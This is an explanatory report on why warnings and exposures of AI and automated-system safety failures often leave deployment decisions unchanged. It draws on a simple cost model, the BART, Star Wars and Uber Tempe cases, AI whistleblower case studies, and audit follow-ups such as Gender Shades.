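# Why Exposing AI Safety Failures Often Does Not Change Deployment Decisions

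## What does it mean for a warning to be right and change nothing?

An AI safety failure occurs when an artificial intelligence system causes harm, or comes close to it, in a way its developer did not intend. Employees, outside researchers, journalists and users find or foresee such failures and report them to the developer or the public. Sometimes the developer changes its plans. In other cases it releases the system or keeps it in use anyway, and the people who objected are later proved right. This pattern is older than AI. Engineers argued against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather the night before it broke apart in January 1986. Scholars of whistleblowing, disaster response, foreign policy and accident law have studied parts of the problem but use different words for the same things, so a few terms need defining first.

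A *warning* is a claim, made before or during a system's use, that the system can fail in a specified harmful way. In *How to warn*, a study of how outsiders alert Western governments to wars and mass atrocities, Meyer and Otto (2016) argue for distinguishing signs of danger from warnings. An odd test result in a log file is a sign, and it becomes a warning when someone tells someone else what could go wrong.

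*Exposure* means making a warning or a failure known outside the organisation responsible. It can come from a journalist, a victim, the organisation itself, or outsiders who carry out an *audit*, a systematic test of a system's behaviour, and publish the result. Often it comes from a *whistleblower*. *The Sound of Silence*, from the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, takes the definition of whistleblowing that researchers use most from a 1985 work by Near and Miceli. It covers current or former members of an organisation who disclose wrongdoing to people who "may be able to effect action". Here the term also covers insiders who disclose a danger that breaks no rule. In both cases, a disclosure counts as whistleblowing even if the people who receive it do nothing.

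A *deployment decision* is a choice to release, delay, restrict, keep or withdraw a system. Decisions about use inside the company that built the system count too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, requires safeguards before public release or large-scale internal use of a model with high hacking ability. *Decision-makers* are the people with authority to make the choice, and they are usually not the people who find the danger. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a delegate, then makes the "go/no-go decisions" and accepts whatever risk remains. The board can reverse the result, and the executives can decide without the advisory group.

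Some of this may change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was redrafting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, alongside early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI also paused certain frontier training, according to *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Kanchwala).

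### Truth, belief and effect

When people complain that a company ignored a warning, they may mean that nobody there believed it, or that people believed it and went ahead anyway. These failures need different remedies, and either can happen whether or not the warning was true.

It is hard to establish whether a warning is true. A warning concerns what can happen, so it can be true even if no harm follows. If an engineer puts the chance of a serious failure at one in six, a year without one does not refute the estimate, and a single disaster does not prove it. If decision-makers act on a true warning and prevent the harm, it is hard to show afterwards that the harm would have occurred. The true warnings that become famous are therefore disproportionately those that failed to prevent harm. Records of whistleblowing have the opposite bias. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30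 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. They note that it contains only successes, because tips that have no effect on the wrongdoing often stay private.

*The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) reviews how people react to news of an impending nuclear accident and describes a sequence: they hear the warning, perceive it, understand it, believe it, and then conclude that it applies to them. The process can stall at any stage. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Firms Can Overcome the Paradox of Preparedness* describes a 2015 study of how vulnerable New Zealand's supply chains were to a pandemic. Neither the government nor the private sector made noticeable changes. The country's leaders had never lived through a pandemic, and a deadly disease in Africa seemed remote. They could accept the study and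 still feel that it didn't apply to them. By 2021 shipping delays were mounting and semiconductor chips were scarce.

Decision-makers can fully believe a warning and still not act on it. The political scientist Christoph Meyer, writing about COVID-19, observed that many experts are satisfied once officials have "heard and understood" them and do not press for their advice to be accepted, prioritised and acted upon. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, also recalls the opposite outcome, when critics accused the British government of overreacting to the 2009 swine flu, which proved much milder than expected. Decision-makers can also change course without believing a warning. A company may pull a product that its managers consider safe because the bad press costs more than the product earns.

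### How much change counts as change

By early 2024 Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, had spent three months trying to get the company to deal with problems in Copilot Designer, a tool that makes images from written prompts. Jones had found that the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualised picture of a woman. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection regulator, and to Microsoft's board, and urged the company to take the tool off the market until it was safer. Microsoft replied publicly that it appreciated the effort and had recommended its internal reporting channels. By then, according to Jones, it had already "refused that recommendation" to remove the tool (quoted in Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot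 image creator pens letter*). Jones also made the smaller request that Microsoft add disclosures to the product.

Soon afterwards the tool began to block some prompts, including "four twenty", and to refuse requests for pictures of children playing assassins with rifles. It still produced images of violent car crashes and Disney characters, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024).

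Sources differ on whether Jones's warning worked. *AI and tech whistleblowers stories*, a set of case studies from AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, lists changes to the product as the outcome. An AIWI newsletter adds that Microsoft never took the tool off the market. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) says the company allegedly kept marketing it "without significant changes". Most of this disagreement is about what counts as success. Jones asked for the tool to be removed, and by that standard the warning failed. If Jones had asked only that certain prompts stop producing certain pictures, the same patch would look like a fair success. A verdict on any case should therefore state both what the warner asked for and how far the organisation went.

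Without the second entry, almost anything can count as a result. AIWI reports an impact on the company in all six of its named cases, a figure it reaches by counting increased public or regulatory scrutiny as impact. Beri and Baker's test is much stricter because it requires an effect on the wrongdoing itself. The scale below separates the possible results.

| Outcome | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
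| No response | The system goes ahead unchanged and the organisation gives no answer | xAI's safety team raised concerns about exposure to child sexual abuse material, and by AIWI's account the company did not act on them |
| Public statement | The organisation answers in words only | Microsoft's first reply to Jones, which O'Brien reported |
| Patch | The organisation fixes particular failures while the system stays in use | The blocked prompts that The Decoder described |
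| Restriction | The organisation limits the system's functions or its users | Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's images of people in 2024, as O'Brien noted |
| Delay | The organisation postpones a release, or the work leading to it | OpenAI's pause in some training, which Kanchwala reported |
| Withdrawal | The organisation takes the system out of use or cancels it | Google ended a product after the protest of an employee, Jack Poulson, in a case from AIWI |
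| Binding rule | A law or a regulator's order constrains later decisions, often those of competitors too | California's SB 53, which AIWI credits partly to former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn" open letter |

The order is rough. A thorough patch can protect more people than a week's delay, and a binding rule may demand nothing beyond paperwork.

Three things can happen to a warning that falls short of its aim. Decision-makers may *ignore* it. They may *absorb* it, adding it to the organisation's language, teams or procedures without changing the decision it concerned. Or somebody may *commodify* it, turning the warning, or the danger it describes, into a product or a way to sell something else.

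Absorption is easy to mistake for success. Google pushed out Timnit Gebru, who worked on AI ethics there, in a dispute over research that executives had blocked from publication. AIWI reports that the case contributed to the creation of the company's responsible AI unit. That is a real change, but AIWI lists no change to a product among the results. Absorption can also be hard to distinguish from commodification. In a comment on the online essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an OpenAI employee says that alignment work, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, gets a huge boost inside the company if its proponents can argue that it will improve the models' abilities or prevent an embarrassing failure in a model already serving customers. The safety work gets done, but product needs strongly influence which safety work it is.

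### A rule for when a warning should matter

Why might a company believe a warning and still go ahead? A small piece of arithmetic shows one way. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real launch. Suppose that a company delays a launch only if

p·s·L + R > C

Here p is the probability of harm and L is the total loss if the harm happens. The company bears only a share, s, of that loss. R is the legal and reputational cost of going ahead once the warning is public, and C is the cost of delay.

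The rule has a well-known precedent in American accident law. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour, with nobody aboard to notice the leak. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that an owner is liable for failing to take a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of an accident times the gravity of the injury. The judge counted the whole injury, whoever suffered it. A company that looks only to its own accounts counts just its share, s·L, and most of what follows comes from the factor s.

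Let p be 17%, which a decision-maker might reach after allowing for how often similar warnings have proved false. Let L be $1 billion, s 10%, R zero and C $50 million. The company's expected loss from launching is 0.17 × 0.10 × $1 billion, or $17 million. Delay would cost it $50 million, so it launches. Society's expected loss is $170 million, which makes the launch look careless by Hand's test. But a full test would also include what customers lose by waiting, and if that came to more than $120 million, launching would be better for society as a whole. The gap between $17 million and $170 million therefore shows that the company has a weak reason to care, but not that the launch is wrong.

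A private warning can change only p. With the other numbers fixed, p·s·L exceeds $50 million only when p exceeds 50%, so the warner would have to convince the company that harm is more likely than not. Few warners can honestly claim that much. Exposure can also raise R, and here it would have to add more than $33 million. Or it can raise s, because once the danger is on the public record, the company will find it harder to tell a court that it did not know, and victims will more easily see whom to sue. If s rises from 10% to 30%, the expected loss becomes $51 million and the company waits.

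But R includes only costs that the company could avoid by waiting. Embarrassment it has already suffered gives it no reason to delay, so even a very damaging scandal can leave R close to zero. The law may add little to R. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that releasing a model without following the company's own safety protocol may violate no existing law. California has since protected some insiders who report a "catastrophic risk", which, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, means death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The imaginary launch, with a loss of exactly $1 billion, would reach the damage threshold but not exceed it.

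The rule gives a disturbing answer for very large dangers because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a firm worth $100 billion risks causing a loss of $10 trillion, s can be no higher than 1%. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* argues that for a company that cared only about money, the end of the world would be no worse than bankruptcy, so it would accept a 10% chance of the world ending to avoid the certain loss of a fifth of its market share.

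The same arithmetic suggests why patches might be common and delays rare. Suppose a fix costs $5 million and halves p. It saves the company $8.5 million in expected loss, so the company pays for it and launches on schedule, but society still faces an expected loss of $85 million. Real precautions can cost far more. Constantin put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and that overhead lasts as long as the monitoring does.

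The rule leaves out a great deal, because an organisation is not a single decision-maker. The essay on responsible employees describes how a company could take a risk that nearly all its staff would refuse. It might hire people who already think p is low. It might replace those who object, so that each objection seems pointless. Or the facts that together reveal the danger might be spread across teams that rarely talk. The essay offers these mechanisms as possibilities and does not claim that they are the main ones. The OpenAI employee who commented on it doubts that deliberate compartmentalisation explains much, at least so far. In this employee's view, teams in a big company fail to talk to each other by default, and changing their course takes a lot of work from higher up.

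Many employees may never see p. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI staff can request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. In many cases, nobody may have estimated p. Hand wrote that the algebra would "possibly" help clarify the idea.

The rule also assumes that delay is one of the options under discussion. Meyer advises people who give warnings to say what should be done as well as what might happen, and the British response to COVID-19 shows why. Officials at first could not conceive of a lockdown like China's or Italy's in their own country, so they did not examine the option in depth, and decision-makers cannot compare the costs of an option they have not examined.

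## Did early warnings about automated systems change what was built?

Engineers were warning about automated systems long before anyone deployed a chatbot, and enough time has passed to see how some of those disputes ended. A commuter railway around San Francisco, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, and Uber's self-driving cars are three well-documented cases. In each, someone working on the project warned of the danger in writing, and the people in charge carried on.

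### The BART engineers

The planners of the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) wanted computers to drive its trains at up to 80 miles an hour, only 90 seconds apart. Westinghouse won the contract for automatic train control in 1967 with the lowest bid, although it had no prototype. A consortium of three engineering firms supervised the work. According to *A Comparable Systems Analysis of San Francisco's BART* (Hickman, 1994), BART itself had only one engineer on its staff until the late 1960s, so almost nobody there could check what the consortium approved.

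Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer at BART, had grave doubts after spending ten months with the Westinghouse team. He described them in five memos to his superiors, the earliest from April 1969. In one he predicted that, once the system was in full operation, a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Max Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with Hjortsvang, sent similar memos and got vague answers and a warning not to become a "troublemaker". Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in another section, thought that BART and the consortium were supervising the installation and testing badly, and that BART was announcing opening dates it could not meet. Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* is based on more than 40 letters, memos, reports and newspaper articles.

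Late in 1971 the three took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board, who circulated a report and then went to the press. The board met in public in February 1972 and backed the management by ten votes to two (one of Unger's sources has eight to two). Managers then worked out who had been talking to Helix. On 3 March they told the three to resign or be fired. The three refused, and the managers fired them without giving written reasons. Friedlander reports that Hjortsvang gave the date as 2 March.

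Even so, BART did not open as its planners had intended. Tests that July and August showed that the control system sometimes lost track of a train. The line had about 1,500 electrically separate blocks of track. A train was supposed to register in the block it occupied, and the system sent lower speed commands to the blocks behind it. If the train failed to register, those blocks went back to the speed for clear track and the next train could hit the undetected train from behind, as the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 91846* (1980) explains.

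On 31 August 1972 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulated BART's safety, let the railway open only with an operator at the controls of each train and supervisors at key stations to hold trains back. This kept trains two stations apart, with at least ten minutes between them. The commission's staff had learned of the flaw through the tests, according to its *Decision No. 83339* (1974). The restriction was imposed before BART carried any paying passengers, but it seems to have resulted more from the regulator's tests than from the three engineers.

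Service began on 11 September. On 2 October a two-car train reached the end of the line at Fremont too fast, went through a sand barrier and stopped on a dirt slope. Roberts, in *BART History*, blames a failed crystal in the train's control circuitry. He mentions a few bruised passengers, though a chronology in the same document records no injuries. Unger's shorter account, *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, attributes the accident to a short circuit in a transistor. In both accounts, the train acted on a wrong speed command. The station supervisors could do nothing about that, because their job was to keep trains apart. The operator on board could not easily catch the error because the cab did not display the commanded speed.

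The Fremont crash proved the three engineers right only in a general way. Their complaints concerned supervision, testing and reliability, and several later studies broadly confirmed them. A 1971 hazard analysis of the control equipment came closest to predicting the accident itself. It identified the possibility of speed commands that were too high, but Hickman found that the consortium had not looked into this further by the time the train crashed.

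The engineers' warning can be linked to later changes through people outside BART. Shortly before the board's vote, Bruder telephoned the president of the California Society of Professional Engineers. In June 1972 the society sent the State Senate a report, which the legislature acknowledged as the starting point for its own investigation, dated 9 November. In January 1973 a panel of three outside experts reported to the Senate on the control system, and according to Roberts, BART based its equipment changes on the panel's analysis. The accident happened during these events, so nobody can say how much the legislature would have done without it.

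The changes took years. Engineers altered the circuitry in the control cars. Computers replaced the station supervisors during 1974, and trains began crossing under the bay that September. BART's safety staff, who had worked under the operations managers trying to open the line, got an independent department in July 1975. The commission did not approve a backup detection system, which let trains run closer together, until June 1980, and it limited the number of trains in the tunnel until BART replaced its flammable seats. By 1976 the Fremont problem had come back in another form. The California Public Utilities Commission (1976) recorded that a wrong speed code there had made a train accelerate towards the end of the track, and that BART appeared to know the reasons but had not found a fix.

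On the scale set out earlier, the managers did not respond to the warning and then punished the engineers for it, while the regulator imposed a restriction. The three engineers sued for $885,000. In January 1975 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) filed a brief urging the court to treat protecting public safety as an implied term of an engineer's contract. BART soon offered a settlement, reportedly $75,000, and the engineers accepted. They were short of money, and they had weakened their case by falsely denying to management that they were behind Helix's intervention.

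The California society was less sure whom to support. Some of its officers accused the local chapter of unethical conduct for criticising other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter, but the society then withdrew from the affair, apparently under pressure from members who worked for the consortium. In 1978 the IEEE set up a procedure to help members whose careers suffered because they had followed its ethics code.

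### Parnas and the Strategic Defense Initiative

David Parnas, a professor of computer science at the University of Victoria in Canada, did not oppose military work. He had consulted for the US Naval Research Laboratory since 1972 and had clearance for secret material. In May 1985, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization asked him to join an advisory panel at $1,000 a day, Parnas (1988) recalls in *SDI*. The organization was the Pentagon office behind President Reagan's "Star Wars" plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight, partly from space. The nine-member panel was to advise on the computers that would run the battle. Parnas resigned on 28 June and enclosed 17 pages of memoranda, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985).

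*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) starts from a difference between software and most other things engineers build. If a beam holds under one load and under a slightly heavier one, it will very probably hold under the loads in between, so a few tests cover many cases. This is not true of programs, because a tiny change in input can send a program down a different path, and a large program has far too many possible states to test one by one. In practice, programmers make large programs dependable by putting them into use, watching them fail and repairing them.

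The programmers of a missile defence would have to guess what the enemy's warheads and decoys would look like. Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack as a test, and a real one would be over before anyone could correct the faults it revealed. So even if the software worked, nobody would have good reason to believe beforehand that it would. Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* that Parnas told a congressional committee in December that the country could never have confidence in the software.

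In *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, some people said Parnas had been too hasty, because the concept was still undeveloped and the panel existed to find such problems and try to solve them. That would be a good answer to an objection to one particular design, but Parnas was objecting to any design whose first realistic test would be a war.

Others were ruder. SAILDART (1985), an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, preserves a draft reply from the files of John McCarthy, a founder of AI research. Its writers accuse the critics of "speaking beyond their competence" to help a political cause. They concede that the work might need new ways to test programs, but they think a determined effort by first-class people has an excellent chance of success. The draft also includes a suggestion from someone named Jastrow that people had already tackled problems of similar length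 and complexity. But people who run a very long program every day also correct it every day, so length was not the main difficulty.

The panel Parnas had left gave a more substantial answer that December, reporting that the software was feasible if the designers avoided tight central control and let the battle stations work largely independently. Fewer things would then have to go right at once, and tests of a single station would be more informative, though this design would not make it possible to test the stations against a realistic attack.

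The warning reached senior people and produced public statements, but it did not visibly change the decision to go on. The index to the Ronald Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985* (1985) lists Parnas's letter and essays among the papers of Jack Matlock, a member of the National Security Council staff. Congress still raised the programme's budget from about $1.4 billion in fiscal year 1985 to about $2.7 billion in 1986, although Reagan had asked for more. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the office and turned it mainly towards defence against shorter-range missiles, but the Soviet Union had dissolved by then, so there is little reason to credit Parnas with the change. Nobody ever built the full system, so his prediction was never tested.

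### Uber and the Tempe crash

Late in 2017 Uber's self-driving unit cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Robbie Miller, a manager in its testing operations, wanted the second person back. On 13 March 2018 Miller sent an 890-word e-mail to seven people, whom Gizmodo lists as Eric Meyhofer, who ran the unit, the software chief Jon Thomason, and five other executives and lawyers. A car was damaged "nearly every other day in February", Miller wrote, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) adds that some of the safety drivers, whose job was to take over if the software failed, appeared to lack proper training or vetting. Miller left for another job that month and so had less to lose than the BART engineers.

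Five days after the e-mail, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But its programmers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept switching her label between vehicle, pedestrian and "other", so it could not predict her path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then delayed braking for a second because Uber had programmed a pause to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver was watching a video on a mobile device.

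In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor oversight of the drivers, and its failure to deal with people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Fortune (2019), citing the board's findings, reported that Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

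Miller's e-mail fits these findings better than the BART memos fit the Fremont accident. It complained about the drivers and proposed putting a second person in each car. That addressed the danger directly, since a driver is less likely to watch a video with a colleague in the next seat. We can only guess whether it would have saved Herzberg, and five days is not long for a company to act on an e-mail. But Uber had put two people in each car until a few months earlier, and it could have parked the cars while it found the staff.

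Uber halted its tests after the death, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there. Eight months after the crash, Uber was planning to return to public roads, according to The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says*. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018 with two employees in each car, a change Miller had asked for about nine months earlier. Uber also changed the software, and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun to brake more than four seconds before the impact.

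On the scale, Uber's response counts as a delay and a patch, both after the death. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles, and to invest $400 million in Aurora. The unit had been losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which explains the sale better than the crash does.

### Who could stop the project

Of the three projects, only BART faced an outside regulator that could refuse to let it open. California law allowed the commission to order any change necessary for safety. Cooney and McCleary (1977) wrote in *Public Utilities Commission Review of Rapid Transit Safety* that most other American systems, including those in Boston, New York and Chicago, did not face such close scrutiny.

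BART's regulator had the power to act before an accident, but it took accidents to get it enough staff to do so properly. The commission had little experience of rapid transit, and its staff worked on BART only part-time before the opening. Two people took on the job full-time in early 1973. The number rose to six in July 1975, after a train had collided with a maintenance vehicle that January and killed someone.

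The NTSB saw this weakness early. In *Safety Methodology in Rail Rapid Transit System Development* (1973), published after Fremont, it urged the industry to abandon the idea of "fail-safe" design and manage hazards systematically. It also recommended that any state agency authorising a transit system have the technical competence to set safety criteria for it.

Arizona had no comparable checkpoint for Uber, and the NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight among the factors behind the Tempe crash. The NTSB can investigate and recommend, but it cannot issue orders. In December 2019, it asked NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, to require safety self-assessments from companies that test self-driving cars. NHTSA (2020) acknowledged the request the following March.

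Some of the people at Uber who could have stopped the cars had received Miller's e-mail. They may have learned little from the crash about the probability of an accident that wasn't already in the e-mail. But the crash clearly made it harder for Uber to continue, because a governor, federal investigators and the press were now involved. Congress could have cut off money for the system Parnas warned about, but that system was years away from use, so it could not fail in public and create similar pressure.

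## How often does exposure change an AI deployment?

BART, the missile shield and Uber's cars became famous partly because of how they ended, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. Estimating how often exposure changes a deployment requires collecting many cases and counting the changes. Several groups have tried something like this, but their figures range from about 1% to 100%, largely because they chose cases differently and counted different things as change.

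### Six whistleblowers on the scale

The 100% figure comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which counts even added scrutiny of a company as an impact. AIWI searched for every known whistleblowing case at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. It narrowed these to cases about AI safety or about the companies building the most capable models. By March 2026 it had published 22 of them, six with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous ones. AIWI asked the whistleblowers for feedback on the case studies but did not contact the companies.

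The six named cases differ much more on the scale of outcomes set out earlier. Only one ended in a withdrawal. In 2018, Jack Poulson spent about a month asking questions inside Google about Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine the company was secretly building for China, then resigned and spoke out. Google ended the project. Other employees had also protested, and AIWI says only that Poulson contributed to the decision.

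In two cases, the company patched its product without withdrawing it. Microsoft added safety features to Copilot Designer after Shane Jones complained. Lukasz Krupski, who worked for Tesla in Norway, reported safety concerns to American regulators, and AIWI credits those reports with contributing to a recall of two million vehicles. Tesla carried out the recall with a software update, and the owners kept their cars.

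AIWI lists no change to a particular product in the other three cases. Frances Haugen disclosed internal Facebook documents about harm from the company's products, and AIWI says her testimony directly shaped the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, almost a year before Haugen went public, so her testimony may have strengthened that law but did not start it. Daniel Kokotajlo's case influenced legislation and employment contracts, and Timnit Gebru's forced departure from Google led to internal reorganisation.

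Of the six cases, one led to a withdrawal, and three led to a changed product if patches count. Neither fraction is a reliable estimate of how often exposure changes a deployment, because AIWI started from cases that were already known. Even if it had drawn the six at random from all AI whistleblowing cases, one withdrawal in six would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 64%, at 95% confidence.

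The anonymous cases are more numerous but harder to score. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers 30 anonymous disclosures that AIWI selected from March 2025 to February 2026, 16 of them related to safety. AIWI's newsletter summarises five of the 16 and mentions an official reaction to only one. In that case, journalists revealed internal Meta rules that allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual exchanges with minors. Forty-four state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation. This scrutiny may or may not lead to a changed product. Some of the disclosures were also only weeks old when AIWI published, so it was too soon to conclude that they had failed to change anything.

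### The audit with a follow-up

Facial analysis offers a better test, because researchers measured the same flaw before and after they exposed it. In the 2018 Gender Shades audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classifies faces in photographs as male or female. They ran photographs of members of parliament, fairly evenly balanced by gender and skin tone, through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

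Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results in December 2017, with the company names removed, and published the named results in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). In the table, the "gap" is the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between the groups that the software served worst and best.

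| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

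All three named companies patched their products. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, while Microsoft and Megvii took about six months. In August 2018, the two unnamed companies' products performed about as well as the named companies' products had the year before.

IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced the new versions, which is direct evidence that the audit prompted the improvements. The pattern of improvement is consistent with this but is weaker evidence. Error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men. However, the software had made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men to begin with, so any general improvement would have shown up mainly in the other groups.

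The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks in the table. Nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they might have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The companies to be named were also not chosen at random. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the first three partly for their market share. The follow-up included Amazon because police forces were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, which makes it a poor example of a company unaffected by exposure. The study is good evidence that naming companies sped up a particular repair, but it cannot show by how much.

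The follow-up audit found a smaller improvement than IBM did. IBM reported that its updated software had an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but it counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. The audit found an error rate of 16.97%.

The repair was also narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) tested Amazon's and Microsoft's facial analysis products on several tasks and found the smallest disparities in gender classification, the task on which earlier audits had publicly embarrassed both companies. This may mean that companies fix only what outsiders test. Even a product that works equally well on every face can help the police watch people, which was many critics' main objection.

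The bigger changes came in June 2020, during mass protests over racism and policing in the United States. IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its software until there was a federal law. On the scale, these are a withdrawal and two restrictions. But they came more than two years after the audit, and the protests also contributed, so the audit deserves only part of the credit. These measurements all describe software from 2017 to 2020 and don't show how accurate face analysis is now.

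### What happens to audits in general

Few audits get this kind of follow-up. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, collected 341 academic audit studies published from 2018 to 2022, mostly at computing conferences, and also looked at audits by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms, consultants and companies. They concluded that only a subset of audits lead to results such as a recall, a redesign or a ban, and called this kind of impact "fairly uncommon". They gave no percentage because the effect of an academic audit is often unclear when the audit is published.

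A percentage might also mislead because many of the academic audits did not ask anyone to change anything. Of the studies that examined a particular product, model or algorithm, about a third mentioned bias in their abstracts but only 14% mentioned accountability. A percentage could group papers that only measured bias with failed requests for change, such as Jones's request to withdraw Copilot Designer.

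Birhane and colleagues found that audits by journalists had the most effect. One investigation helped end a liver-transplant allocation algorithm that favoured wealthy urban patients. Others led to a legal settlement that required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, helped reverse the grades that an algorithm had given to school-leavers. However, the journalism they reviewed came from ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent outlets doing this work. Less prominent newsrooms may have published many investigations that changed nothing.

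It can be hard to tell which exposure caused a change. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, paid a consultancy called ORCAA to audit some of its products. It later said it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. A researcher could count this as a success in a collection of audits or in a collection of complaints to regulators.

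### Systems that their owners gave up

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) worked backwards from the outcomes of 40 campaigns to get rid of an algorithm. It defines abandonment as a decision to stop designing, developing or using a system because of actual or potential harm. A repair does not count, so this test is much harder to pass than AIWI's. Owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems at the time of writing.

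They describe a typical sequence. Someone discovers that the system exists or does harm, and critics gather evidence about how it behaves. The critics publicize their findings and argue with the owner, who decides whether to repair, keep or drop the system. The last phase is what happens after the system is gone. The order varies, and campaigns often return to an earlier phase.

The time between exposure and change varies widely. Oregon's human services department halted a child-welfare tool two weeks after an Associated Press story, having piloted it for four years. Arkansas took three years and a state court ruling to stop using an algorithm that had cut disabled people's hours of home care. Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice rather than under a legal order, but few publicly explained why.

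The proportion of 24 out of 40 depends on how Johnson and colleagues chose their cases, so it should not be read as a 60% success rate. They began with examples they knew from research, searched incident databases and asked experts. From what they found, they picked cases that covered different fields and had enough documents to support a timeline, and they stopped adding cases when they were no longer learning anything new. This is a sensible way to learn how abandonment happens, but they did not choose the cases to measure a success rate.

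The study counted a product as abandoned if at least one organisation had dropped it. PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen, counted as abandoned because some cities stopped using it, yet public records showed that dozens of American cities had contracts with the company. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, its maker changed its name to Geolitica. In 2023 SoundThinking, another police-technology company, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property, and it was still maintaining versions of the software when the study appeared. The withdrawal in Los Angeles may therefore have changed nothing for people in other cities.

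*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a larger collection from the Data Justice Lab, lists 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. It includes no cases where exposure failed to change a deployment. The public bodies stopped 31 of the systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums, nearly all on facial recognition, that seem to have come before any use.

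Redden and colleagues also recorded why each system stopped, and most stopped for more than one reason. The most common, in 31 cases, was the government's own doubt about whether the system worked. Criticism or protest from civil society contributed in 26 cases, critical media coverage in 24 and legal action in 19.

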